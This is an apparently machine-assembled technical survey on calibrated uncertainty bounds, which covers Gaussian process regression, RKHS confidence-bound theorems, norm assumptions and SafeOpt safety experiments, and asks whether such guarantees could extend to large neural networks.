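# Whether calibrated uncertainty bounds from kernel methods can scale to large neural networks

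## Error bars, calibration and Gaussian processes

Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far a prediction may lie from the truth. In a forecast of 20 degrees, give or take 2, the "give or take 2" is the error bar, and it helps the reader judge how much to rely on the forecast. Kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with old ones, have a well-developed theory of error bars. Under certain assumptions, that theory includes a proof that the bars are wide enough. Neural networks, which underlie most current AI systems, have no such proof, but a good deal of research has examined how much of the kernel theory applies to them anyway.

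### What a bare prediction leaves out

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. The trained network returns an output for any input, and its output for an input unlike all the examples looks no different from the rest. Networks that sort inputs into classes also return a score for each class, with the scores summing to one. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give two reasons not to read these scores as probabilities. First, training optimises for accurate outputs, so a score of 99.9% need not go with a better chance of being right than a score of 95%. Second, the scores sum to one even when none of the classes fits, so a zip-code reader shown a squashed bug still divides the whole score among the ten digits. Adding a "none of the above" class would require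 training data for everything that might belong in it, which developers do not have.

Safety researchers want error bars mainly to detect when a system is outside its competence. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive in San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. A reliable alarm could let people use such a system where it works without it causing harm elsewhere. The system could also abstain, either by declining to answer or by handing the decision to a person. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats as an open research problem how agents could abstain on unsafe or low-confidence items while their overseer still learns as much as possible. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* agenda includes a more ambitious idea, the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, which would explicitly track its uncertainty about statements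 in ordinary language.

Error bars also guard against acting on an overestimated value. When a system chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if every estimate is right on average, because the system is more likely to choose an option whose error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each truly worth 0 and have independent, unbiased estimates with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

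*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to loops that keep a proposed change when its measured results are good. Suppose a change lowers performance by e, and the measurement is unbiased with noise of standard deviation e. If the loop keeps the change only when the measured effect is positive, the average error among the kept measurements is about 1.53e, so the harmful change looks like an improvement.

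In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write N answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and used a reward model (a second network that scores answers) to pick the best one. As N grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512, because a larger pool contains more odd answers that the reward model overrates. When they subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar answers from each score, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks far from the data used to train the penalty, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a simplified linear setting, but the proof does not cover the neural networks themselves.

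### Calibration, coverage and two kinds of interval

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, on average over some distribution of inputs. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that reads retinal scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease show disease. These probabilities help a doctor, who would order different tests at 0.1% and at 30%, even though disease is unlikely in both cases. But a calibrated system can still be uninformative. If one patient in ten has the disease, a program that ignores the scan and prints 10% every time is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the distribution of inputs, so a system may lose it when moved to a hospital with a different scanner.

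When the prediction is a quantity, the error bar is an interval, and the matching notion is coverage, the probability that an interval, band or set contains the true value. This probability depends on what is treated as random. A frequentist holds the truth fixed and lets the data vary, so a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the truth in 95% of repeated datasets. A Bayesian starts from a prior distribution over possible truths, updates it on the data, and reports a credible interval, which contains a stated share of the resulting posterior distribution. If the truth is drawn from the prior, 95% credible intervals contain it 95% of the time, but their coverage may be far lower for a particular truth that is unusual under the prior.

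When the unknown is a whole function f, we want a confidence band, which is a set of intervals, one at each input, built so that the fixed true function lies inside all of them at once with a stated probability.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would reduce. More data would not reduce the noise in the outcomes, since two patients with identical scans may fare differently no matter how many past scans we have. A band around f covers only epistemic uncertainty, so a forecast of the next measured outcome has to add the noise.

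### On average, at one input, or everywhere

Write C(x) for the interval at input x, and 1 − α for the promised coverage. The weakest promise is an average over inputs. For an input X drawn at random from some distribution,

P( f(X) ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

Conformal prediction, a method that needs only a model and some held-out labelled data, gives a guarantee of this average kind for outcomes. An average of 90% is compatible with intervals that always succeed on nine tenths of the inputs and always fail on the last tenth. A pointwise guarantee rules that out, because it holds at each given x separately:

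for every x, P( f(x) ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − α.

A uniform guarantee moves "for every x" inside the probability, and this is what a confidence band provides:

P( f(x) ∈ C(x) for every x ) ≥ 1 − α.

Intervals must be much wider if they are all to hold at once. If 100 inputs have independent normal errors and each gets a 95% interval of ±1.96 standard deviations, five intervals miss on average, and the chance that all of them hold is about 0.6%. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 100 intervals, which widens each to ±3.48 standard deviations.

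The extra width is useful when the input is chosen using the estimates. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90% intervals for a set of candidates, then looked only at the candidate with the highest measurement. When the data held no real signal, that candidate's interval contained the true value in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. With a strong signal, coverage was 88.8%, because the candidate with the highest measurement was then nearly always the best one. Each interval had 90% coverage on its own, but choosing the highest measurement tended to select intervals that had missed the true value. A guarantee that holds on average over inputs doesn't prevent this, because a selected input is no longer a random draw. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same warning about conformal sets.

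A uniform guarantee still holds at the input an optimiser picks, because if every interval contains its true value, so does the interval at that input, whatever the selection rule. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, call this buying "simultaneity insurance". *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves the converse, that validity under every possible selection rule requires simultaneous coverage. *Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* (2026) describes a rule that shows why. The rule picks an interval that misses whenever there is one, so the chance of covering the selected value equals the chance that no interval misses.

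Few optimisers are that adversarial, but an attacker who searches for inputs that break a model comes close. UK AISI argues that, for safety arguments in general, average-case behaviour gives little assurance if an attacker can force the model into rare, unsafe states.

Uniform coverage also has a weakness. It is a probability over all datasets, so it can be high overall but low in the unlucky ones. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one good candidate among worthless ones, using 90% intervals widened by a Bonferroni correction. The selected candidate's interval contained the true value in 98.3% of all runs, but in only 81.1% of runs where a worthless candidate was selected. They therefore prefer intervals whose coverage holds given which candidate was selected, but concede that this requirement is sometimes so strict that the data can establish almost nothing.

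Bonferroni's correction does not work for a function with infinitely many inputs, because each interval's share of the permitted error would be zero. A band for a whole function needs some link between the values of f at different inputs, and a kernel supplies that link.

### Kernels and the spaces they generate

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x'|²/2), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide, about 0.8 when they are 0.67 apart and about 0.01 when they are 3 apart. To qualify as a kernel, a similarity measure must make the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) non-negative for any finite list of inputs and any weights c₁, …, cₙ. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain how a kernel leads to both a space of functions and a probability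 distribution over functions.

Fixing one argument of a kernel gives a function of the other. For the squared-exponential kernel, k(·, x₁) is a bump centred on x₁. Weighted sums of such functions, together with the limits of these sums, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The RKHS norm, written ‖f‖, measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. For a weighted sum f = Σ cᵢk(·, xᵢ), its square is the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), so a single bump of height 3 has norm 3 if k(x, x) = 1. The norm limits how quickly a function can change. Again with k(x, x) = 1, the values of f at two inputs of similarity 0.8 differ by at most √0.4 · ‖f‖, or about 0.63 times the norm. Knowing the norm therefore limits the values f can take at unmeasured inputs.

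The probability distribution is a Gaussian process (GP), a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at x and x', so similar inputs have strongly correlated values.

### Gaussian process regression

GP regression uses a Gaussian process as the prior for an unknown function, usually with mean zero. The data are n observations yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, where the noise is independent and normal with variance σ². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, kₓ the column of n similarities between a new input x and the observed ones, y the column of observations, and I the identity matrix. The posterior is again a Gaussian process. Its mean and variance at x are

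μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus a second term, which is the amount by which the observations reduce it.

Kernel ridge regression gives the same mean without a prior. It searches the RKHS for the function that minimises the average squared error on the data plus a penalty λ‖f‖², and with λ = σ²/n the solution is exactly μ. Kanagawa and colleagues also give the standard deviation s(x) a non-Bayesian interpretation, which assumes only a limit on complexity. At an input without an observation, √(s²(x) + σ²) is the largest possible prediction error when the unknown function and the noise, measured together by a suitably extended norm, have size at most 1.

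A single observation is enough to see the formulas at work. Let y = 1 at the input x₁, with k(x, x) = 1 everywhere and σ² = 0.01. The matrix K + σ²I is then just the number 1.01. At an input whose similarity to x₁ is 0.8,

μ = 0.8 × 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.79

s² = 1 − 0.8² / 1.01 ≈ 0.366, so s ≈ 0.61.

At an input whose similarity to x₁ is 0, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the same as in the prior, because the observation gives no information about that input. At x₁ itself, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.10.

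The example also separates the two sources of error. A hundred repeated measurements at x₁ would shrink s there from 0.10 to 0.01, but the next single measurement would still scatter around f(x₁) with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the input of similarity 0.8, no number of repeats at x₁ would bring s below 0.60, and only observations at other inputs could do so.

The observation y does not appear in the formula for the variance. Rasmussen and Williams's textbook chapter *Regression* notes that this is a property of the Gaussian distribution. With the kernel and noise level fixed, s(x) therefore depends only on where the measurements were taken. If the measurement had been 5, the mean at similarity 0.8 would be 3.96 and the standard deviation would still be 0.61, even though a value of 5 is about five standard deviations out under the prior and should make one doubt the prior.

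The range μ ± 2s, here from −0.42 to 2.00, is roughly a 95% credible interval at one input, but it is not yet a confidence band. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, which studies algorithms that tune a machine such as a robot while trying to avoid settings that would damage it. First, the algorithm chooses each new setting from its own estimates, so the bounds have to hold at all inputs at once, whereas s(x) describes one input at a time. Second, the robot is fixed, but the Bayesian calculation treats it as a random draw from the prior. The common bounds that deal with both problems have the form μ(x) ± β·s(x), where the multiplier β is large enough that coverage can be proved.

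All of this assumes a kernel chosen in advance and a matrix with one row for each observation. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of observations, and Rasmussen and Williams already used an approximation for a robot-arm dataset of 44,484 examples. UK AISI describes training a modern network as involving billions of parameters and trillions of tokens (fragments of text). Rudner and Toner judged in 2024 that nobody could give mathematical guarantees for the uncertainty estimates of such systems without unrealistic assumptions.

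Kernel theory might give networks with billions of weights only a formula for an uncertainty score, computed much as one computes s(x) for a Gaussian process. That score might also prove to be calibrated when researchers test it on familiar data. A proven bound whose assumptions someone can check for the network in question would be much more useful, and only such a bound could justify letting an optimiser choose the input.

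## The confidence bound for kernel regression

Kernel regression has a confidence bound of the form μ(x) ± β·s(x), with an explicit formula for the multiplier β. The proof is short, and going through it step by step shows where each assumption is used.

### The theorem

Suppose that f lies in the RKHS of a kernel k and that its norm is at most B. Someone measures f at inputs x₁, x₂, … and may choose each input in the light of earlier results. Each measurement is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ is R-sub-Gaussian. This means that

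E[ exp(tεᵢ) ] ≤ exp(R²t²/2) for every real number t,

given everything that happened up to and including the choice of xᵢ. Normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation R satisfies the condition with equality, and any mean-zero noise that stays between −R and R satisfies it too. The condition forces the noise to have mean zero, and it makes errors of many times R very rare. Thermal noise in a resistor fits. The log-normal distribution, which economists use for company sizes, has too heavy a tail, as Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, explain.

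Write λ for the noise variance that the user enters into the formulas for μ and s, where σ² stood before. (It is n times the penalty λ of kernel ridge regression.) Let Kₙ be the kernel matrix of the first n inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ βₙ · sₙ(x) for every input x and every sample size n,

where

βₙ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The bound holds for every sample size at once, so the user may stop measuring at any time, even for reasons that depend on the data. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, stress that they use the Gaussian process only to design the algorithm, so we don't have to assume that f is a draw from it. λ also doesn't have to equal the true noise variance.

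This version of the formula comes from the 2024 study of safe Bayesian optimisation by Fiedler and colleagues, who derived it from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis. Their main statement of the formula omits the square root on the determinant, but the calculation just below includes it. The misprint makes the band too wide, so the guarantee still holds for anyone who used it.

As an example, take B = 2, R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, so that R/√λ = 1. Let δ = 0.01, and suppose the data have a log-determinant of 20. Then

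β = 2 + √(20 + 9.21) ≈ 7.4.

The usual band of μ ± 2s is about a quarter as wide. In this example, a multiplier of 2 would be enough only if there were no noise, because B alone contributes 2.

### The bias

Let h = (K + λI)⁻¹kₓ be the column of weights that the posterior mean gives to the observations, so that μ(x) = Σ hᵢyᵢ. Substituting yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ splits the error in two:

f(x) − μ(x) = [ f(x) − Σ hᵢf(xᵢ) ] − Σ hᵢεᵢ.

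The bracketed term is the bias, the error that would remain if the measurements had no noise and the weights stayed the same. The last sum is the contribution of the measurement noise to the prediction.

An RKHS has an inner product with a convenient property: the inner product of f with the function k(·, x) is f(x). The bias is therefore the inner product of f with

k(·, x) − Σ hᵢk(·, xᵢ),

which is the part of the bump at x that the weighted bumps at the measured inputs fail to reproduce. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. The norm of f is at most B, and multiplying out the square of the other norm gives

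‖k(·, x) − Σ hᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖² = s²(x) − λ Σ hᵢ².

So the bias is at most B·s(x). Here s(x) serves as a worst-case error, as in the non-Bayesian interpretation by Kanagawa and colleagues.

### The noise

The noise is easy to handle at a single input when the measurement locations are chosen in advance, because a weighted sum of sub-Gaussian errors is also sub-Gaussian. Here the sum has scale R·√(Σ hᵢ²), which is at most R·s(x)/√λ by the identity above. With 99% probability the sum is within 3.26 times its scale, which would give β = 5.3 in the example, without a log-determinant term.

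A band has to hold at all inputs, though, and the weights change from one input to the next. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz separates the input from the noise:

|Σ hᵢεᵢ| ≤ (s(x)/√λ) · N, where N² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.

The number N is the same for every x, so a limit on N limits the effect of the noise everywhere.

That limit comes from an argument about betting. Fix a function g, and imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and whose wealth after n measurements is

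Mₙ(g) = exp( Σ [ g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − g(xᵢ)²/2 ] ).

Each new measurement multiplies this wealth by a factor whose expectation, given the past, is at most 1, by the sub-Gaussian condition with t = g(xᵢ)/R. The wealth is therefore a supermartingale, a process that never grows on average given its past. This holds even if the experimenter uses earlier noise to choose xᵢ, because the choice still comes before εᵢ. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) contains a short proof along these lines for functions with finitely many parameters.

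Nobody knows in advance which g would profit most from the noise, so the proof averages the wealth over all of them, with g drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k/λ. The average is again a supermartingale that starts at 1, and a Gaussian integral turns it into

exp( N²/(2R²) ) / √det(I + K/λ).

According to Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If it never does, taking logarithms gives

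N² ≤ R² · ( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

at every sample size, and adding the bias gives the theorem. Statisticians call this a self-normalised inequality, because it measures the accumulated noise against a scale that the inputs themselves determine. An RKHS can have infinitely many dimensions, so Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, prove the result for finitely many coordinates and then take a limit.

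### The log-determinant as information

Half of ln det(I + K/λ) is the mutual information between the function and the measurements, if f is a draw from the Gaussian process and the noise is normal with variance λ. In other words, it measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about f. It also splits into one term for each measurement:

ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) = Σ ln( 1 + sᵢ₋₁²(xᵢ)/λ ),

where sᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) is the posterior standard deviation at xᵢ just before the i-th measurement. A measurement adds a lot where the function is still uncertain and little where earlier data have already settled it.

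With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, the first measurement adds ln 101, or about 4.6, to the log-determinant. A second measurement at the same input adds only 0.7. A hundred measurements at that input add a total of 9.2, about the same as two measurements at inputs with similarity 0. The log-determinant of 20 in the example is therefore less than single measurements at five unrelated inputs would produce.

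Single measurements at a thousand unrelated inputs would bring the log-determinant to about 4,615 and β to 70. At a measured input, where s is 0.10, the band would then be μ ± 7. This band is valid but vacuous, because a function of norm 2 cannot exceed 2 in size anywhere when k(x, x) = 1. Each measurement still locates f at its own input to within about 0.1 or 0.2, but the band is much wider because the multiplier β has to cover the combined effect of a thousand errors.

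How fast the log-determinant can grow depends on the kernel and on the number of input dimensions d. This growth is usually measured by the maximum information gain γₙ, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) over all choices of n inputs. For a linear kernel, γₙ grows at most like d·ln n, and for the squared-exponential kernel, Chowdhury and Gopalan cite a rate of (ln n)^(d+1). The known upper limit grows faster for Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives it as n^(d/(2ν+d)) for a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν, apart from logarithmic factors. With ν = 5/2, the exponent is 1/6 in one dimension and 4/5 in twenty.

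### From a multiplier of 1,360 to one of 6

The first bound of the form μ ± β·s for a fixed function came from Srinivas and colleagues in 2010. They were studying GP-UCB, an algorithm that looks for the maximum of a function by repeatedly trying the input where the upper edge of the band is highest. Their multiplier was

√( 2B² + 300·γ·ln³(n/δ) ),

and it required a known limit on the size of every noise value. With B = 2, δ = 0.01, 50 measurements and γ = 10 (a log-determinant of 20), it comes to about 1,360.

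In 2017, Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced this to B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) and extended it to sub-Gaussian noise. With the kernel rescaled to match the earlier example, their multiplier is about 7.6. Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis already contained a slightly better inequality, but Whitehouse and colleagues later pointed out that most researchers had overlooked it.

Both published bounds still contained γ, which is hard to compute. The known formulas mostly describe how γ grows as n becomes large, which doesn't give an engineer with 50 measurements the number they need. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore replaced γ with a log-determinant computed from the inputs actually measured. The user then learns the width of the band only after collecting the data, which is early enough for many applications. Until then,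 control engineers had mostly picked a constant multiplier by hand and lost the guarantee. This practice persisted, and in 2024 Fiedler and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning machines safely, had used such a heuristic.

Whitehouse and colleagues kept the same band but let λ grow with the planned number of measurements. A larger λ shrinks the noise part of β but increases s(x). With this choice of λ, they proved that GP-UCB's average shortfall from the best input goes to zero for Matérn kernels in general, which earlier analyses had failed to show.

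Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, make the same assumptions about f and the noise and prove that their bounds are always tighter than those of Abbasi-Yadkori and of Chowdhury and Gopalan. They compute the highest and lowest values at x among all functions that have norm at most B and pass close enough to the observations.

Using the norm limit again can narrow the theorem's interval, as the single measurement y = 1 at x₁ shows. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the theorem gives β = 5.7 and places f(x₁) between 0.42 and 1.56. At a second input, whose similarity to x₁ is 0.8, the theorem's interval runs from −2.7 to 4.3, which is wider than the range from −2 to 2 given by the norm limit alone. But a function with norm at most 2 and a value between 0.42 and 1.56 at x₁ must lie between −0.84 and 2.00 at the second input.

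Flynn and Reeb's method also has a simpler version with an explicit multiplier. As given in *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026), this version combines the two parts of β by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the example with a log-determinant of 20, this gives √(4 + 29.21), or about 5.8 instead of 7.4.

### Different assumptions about the noise

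Multiplying all of β by s(x) makes the bound looser than necessary far from the data. At an input unrelated to x₁, the weight h is zero, so the noise cannot affect the prediction and the error is at most B = 2. The theorem's bound there is 5.7 because it multiplies the noise part of β by the full prior standard deviation.

Teutsch and colleagues avoid this by bounding the noise sum Σ hᵢεᵢ directly at each point of a fine grid, then using the smoothness of the kernel to cover the inputs in between. In simulations with up to 1,000 measurements in one, two and three dimensions, their band enclosed a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting, and the advantage grew with the dimension. The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues gives a bound for inputs that do not depend on the noise. With few data, this bound was sometimes narrower than Teutsch's, by up to 7.5%, but it deteriorated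 as data accumulated.

The grid method also works for correlated noise and some heavier-tailed noise if the user can bound the relevant parameters. If the user knows only the variance, the multiplier grows with the square root of the number of grid points and soon becomes impractically large. Teutsch and colleagues treat the inputs as fixed in advance, so their proof does not replace the theorem when an algorithm chooses inputs based on earlier results.

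*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds without using probability. The noise can be biased or correlated, but its energy, Σ εᵢ², must have a known limit. The paper finds the exact highest and lowest values of f(x) among all functions and noise sequences that fit the data and respect the limits. Each bound is again a GP mean plus or minus a multiple of a standard deviation, with λ chosen separately for each input. If the noise in the single measurement cannot exceed 0.1, f(x₁) lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the value at similarity 0.8 lies between −0.35 and 1.88.

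Lahr and colleagues compared this bound with Abbasi-Yadkori's on random functions of norm 1, with independent noise of at most 0.01. Their bound was much tighter with few measurements but stopped improving as the number rose towards 1,000. Independent errors tend to cancel, but a worst-case bound has to allow for errors that don't. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound kept tightening, which is correct for independent noise but misleading if the instrument has a constant bias. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) develops deterministic, worst-case bounds for functions with several outputs.

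*Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2026) mainly bounds the expected maximum of a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, which could be useful for estimating an average peak flood level, for example. It uses chaining, which approximates each input by points from a succession of ever finer sets and adds up the changes in function value along the way. Because the bound applies to an average over random functions, it gives no coverage guarantee for one fixed f and does not tighten the theorem's band.

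### Whether the log-determinant can go

The noise part of β grows with the square root of the log-determinant. In 2021, Vakili and colleagues asked whether a better proof could replace that growth with a power of ln n, and in November 2026 Hu and Simchi-Levi showed that no proof can do this in general.

Their counterexample uses the sum of a linear kernel and a periodic kernel on a two-dimensional domain, and a function that is linear in the first coordinate. The experimenter uses the noise in earlier measurements to choose where to measure next, so that the estimated slope moves away from the true one. For large enough n, the error at a point fixed before any data arrive then exceeds a constant times (B + (R/√λ)·√γₙ)·s(x) with probability at least 6/11. So the theorem's multiplier has the right order of growth for this kernel. The question remains open for the Matérn and squared-exponential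 kernels on their own.

The counterexample depends on choosing inputs in response to noise. If the inputs are independent of the noise and the kernel meets suitable conditions, the multiplier need only grow logarithmically with n. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) uses this result for normal noise by separating the data that guide the search from the data that determine the band. A dataset assembled without looking at the labels could also qualify for the smaller multiplier, but the limit on the norm of f would still be necessary.

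### The premises

A user who wants to rely on the theorem's band has to establish the following.

1. **The kernel was fixed before anyone saw the labels.** In the proof, the kernel cannot depend on the noise it is about to meet. Practitioners usually tune a kernel's length-scale and other settings on the same data, and the 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues notes that the theorem does not directly cover this.

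2. **The true function lies in the RKHS of that kernel.** Otherwise f has no finite norm in that space, and the bound on the bias has nothing to start from.

3. **Someone knows a number B that is at least the norm of f.** If the norm is really 10 and the user enters 2, the allowance for bias is five times too small. The formula offers no help in finding B.

4. **The noise has mean zero given the past, and someone knows its scale R.** A sensor that always reads slightly high violates this premise however many measurements it takes.

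5. **The log-determinant is small enough for the band to be useful.** The theorem remains true without this premise, and a user can check it by computing the determinant. For a network's features, as for a thousand unrelated inputs, the answer decides whether the band excludes anything.

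## Knowing the norm of the unknown function

The theorem's hardest premise to establish is that the norm of f has a known limit B. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to know this limit before anyone has measured f.

### What the norm measures

Doubling a function doubles its norm, so B depends partly on the size of f. It also depends on how fast f varies. Many kernels, including the squared-exponential one, depend only on the difference x − x'. For such a kernel on the real line,

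‖f‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |F(ω)|² / S(ω) dω,

where F and S are the Fourier transforms of f and of the kernel, and ω is the frequency. S(ω) is close to zero at high frequencies, so dividing by it gives a very large weight to rapid variation in f.

For the kernel exp(−|x − x'|²/2), a bump of height 1 and width w, f(x) = exp(−x²/(2w²)), has RKHS norm w/(2w² − 1)^(1/4). The norm is 1 at width 1, 1.26 at width 0.75, and 2.4 at width 0.71. At width 0.70 the norm is infinite and the bump is not in the RKHS, although on a plot it would look much like the bump of width 0.75. With a Matérn kernel, the norm is finite for every positive width. For ν = 3/2 in one dimension, halving the width of an already narrow bump multiplies its norm by about 2.8.

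*Contributions to Kernel Methods in Systems and Control* (Fiedler, 2025) reviews the known ways of writing the norm, including the Fourier formula. These help with intuition and proofs, but Fiedler knows of no way to get a value for B from what an engineer ordinarily knows about a machine, except in trivial cases. Most users of kernel methods never notice this problem because their algorithms don't need B. For example, a support vector machine works without it, and the norm of f only affects how quickly the algorithm learns. But error bounds, including the worst-case bounds of Lahr and colleagues, do need B.

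### Data give only a lower limit

If the measurements have no noise, f is one of the functions in the RKHS that match them, so its norm is at least as large as the smallest norm among those functions. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, recall that in general a finite dataset gives only this lower bound.

To see why there is no upper limit, pick an input z that nobody has measured, and take the function

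g = k(·, z) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ),

with the weights wᵢ chosen so that g is zero at every measured input. It is a bump at z that vanishes at all the data points. Adding any multiple of g to f leaves every observation unchanged.

With a single noise-free observation y = 1 at x₁ and a point z whose similarity to x₁ is 0.8, g is k(·, z) − 0.8k(·, x₁). It equals 0 at x₁ and 0.36 at z, and its norm is 0.6. The function with the smallest norm that fits the observation is k(·, x₁), which has norm 1 and equals 0.8 at z. Adding 10g to it raises the value at z to 4.4 and the norm to 6.1, and adding 100g raises them to 36.8 and 60. All three functions fit the observation exactly. More measurements would confine the added bump to smaller gaps, where the same height requires a larger norm, but any finite number of measurements leaves gaps.

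Noise makes even the lower limit less reliable. If f is zero everywhere, the posterior mean still has a positive norm because it fits some of the noise.

### SafeOpt without the right norm

SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm mentioned earlier, looks for the maximum of a function while avoiding every input where the function falls below a threshold h. It starts from inputs that someone knows to be safe. At each step it computes the band μ ± β·s and uses the band's lower edge, ℓ(x), to extend the safe set. If x is already in the set, a new input x' joins it when

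ℓ(x) − L·|x − x'| ≥ h,

where L is a known limit on the slope of f. SafeOpt then measures at a safe input that might be the maximum or might help to extend the set, and prefers the one where the band is widest. If the band misses f, an unsafe input can enter the set.

Published implementations used hand-picked multipliers of 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested a multiplier of 2 with the correct kernel. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2 and, for each function, 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands for each function failed to contain the whole function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum possible for that average (about 4,450), so the bands must have failed in nearly every dataset for some functions and in hardly any for many others.

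The experiment's design probably explains this. All the measurements were at inputs between 0 and 1, but the check covered all inputs from −2 to 2. The kernel's length-scale was only about 0.14, so over most of the unmeasured part the band covers values from −2 to 2. A function of norm 10 can reach 10 there, and one that exceeds 2 escapes the band whatever the measurements are. The experiment therefore shows that the band is unreliable where there are no data, but not that a multiplier of 2 fails a quarter of the time close to the data.

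Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions. With a multiplier of 2, it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, though the average over all 100 was much lower. The table gives their results for the multiplier of 2 and for the theorem's multiplier with three values of B. The permitted failure probability was 1%. Final performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the true maximum that the algorithm covered.

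| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (the true norm) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average rate of unsafe runs is still below 1%. But the theorem's limit of 1% applies to each function separately, and one function has a rate of 13%, so the average doesn't show whether the guarantee held. The rate for each function matters because an engineer with one robot has only one function, and it could be the one with the 13% rate.

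With B set to the true norm, no run was unsafe, but in 30% of runs the algorithm never got started because the band was too wide to establish that any further input was safe. Doubling B raised this to 68%. A generous guess therefore makes the algorithm less likely to start, and Fiedler and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as generous.

### Why a band cannot find its own width

A band built on a cautious assumption cannot narrow by itself if the function f turns out to be smooth. Estimators can adapt to unknown smoothness, coming about as close to f as they would if its smoothness were known.

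Call a function on the interval from 0 to 1 rough if only its slope is bounded, and smooth if its second derivative is bounded too. With n observations, the best band has a width of order (ln n/n)^(1/3) for the rough class and (ln n/n)^(2/5) for the smooth class. Ignoring constants, a million observations give widths of 0.024 and 0.011. Mark Low proved in 1997 that no band can have both guaranteed coverage over the rough class and the faster rate on the smooth one. *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) gives a version of this result in which any band with guaranteed coverage over the rough class has a worst-case average width over the smooth class that exceeds the faster rate by a factor that grows without limit as n increases.

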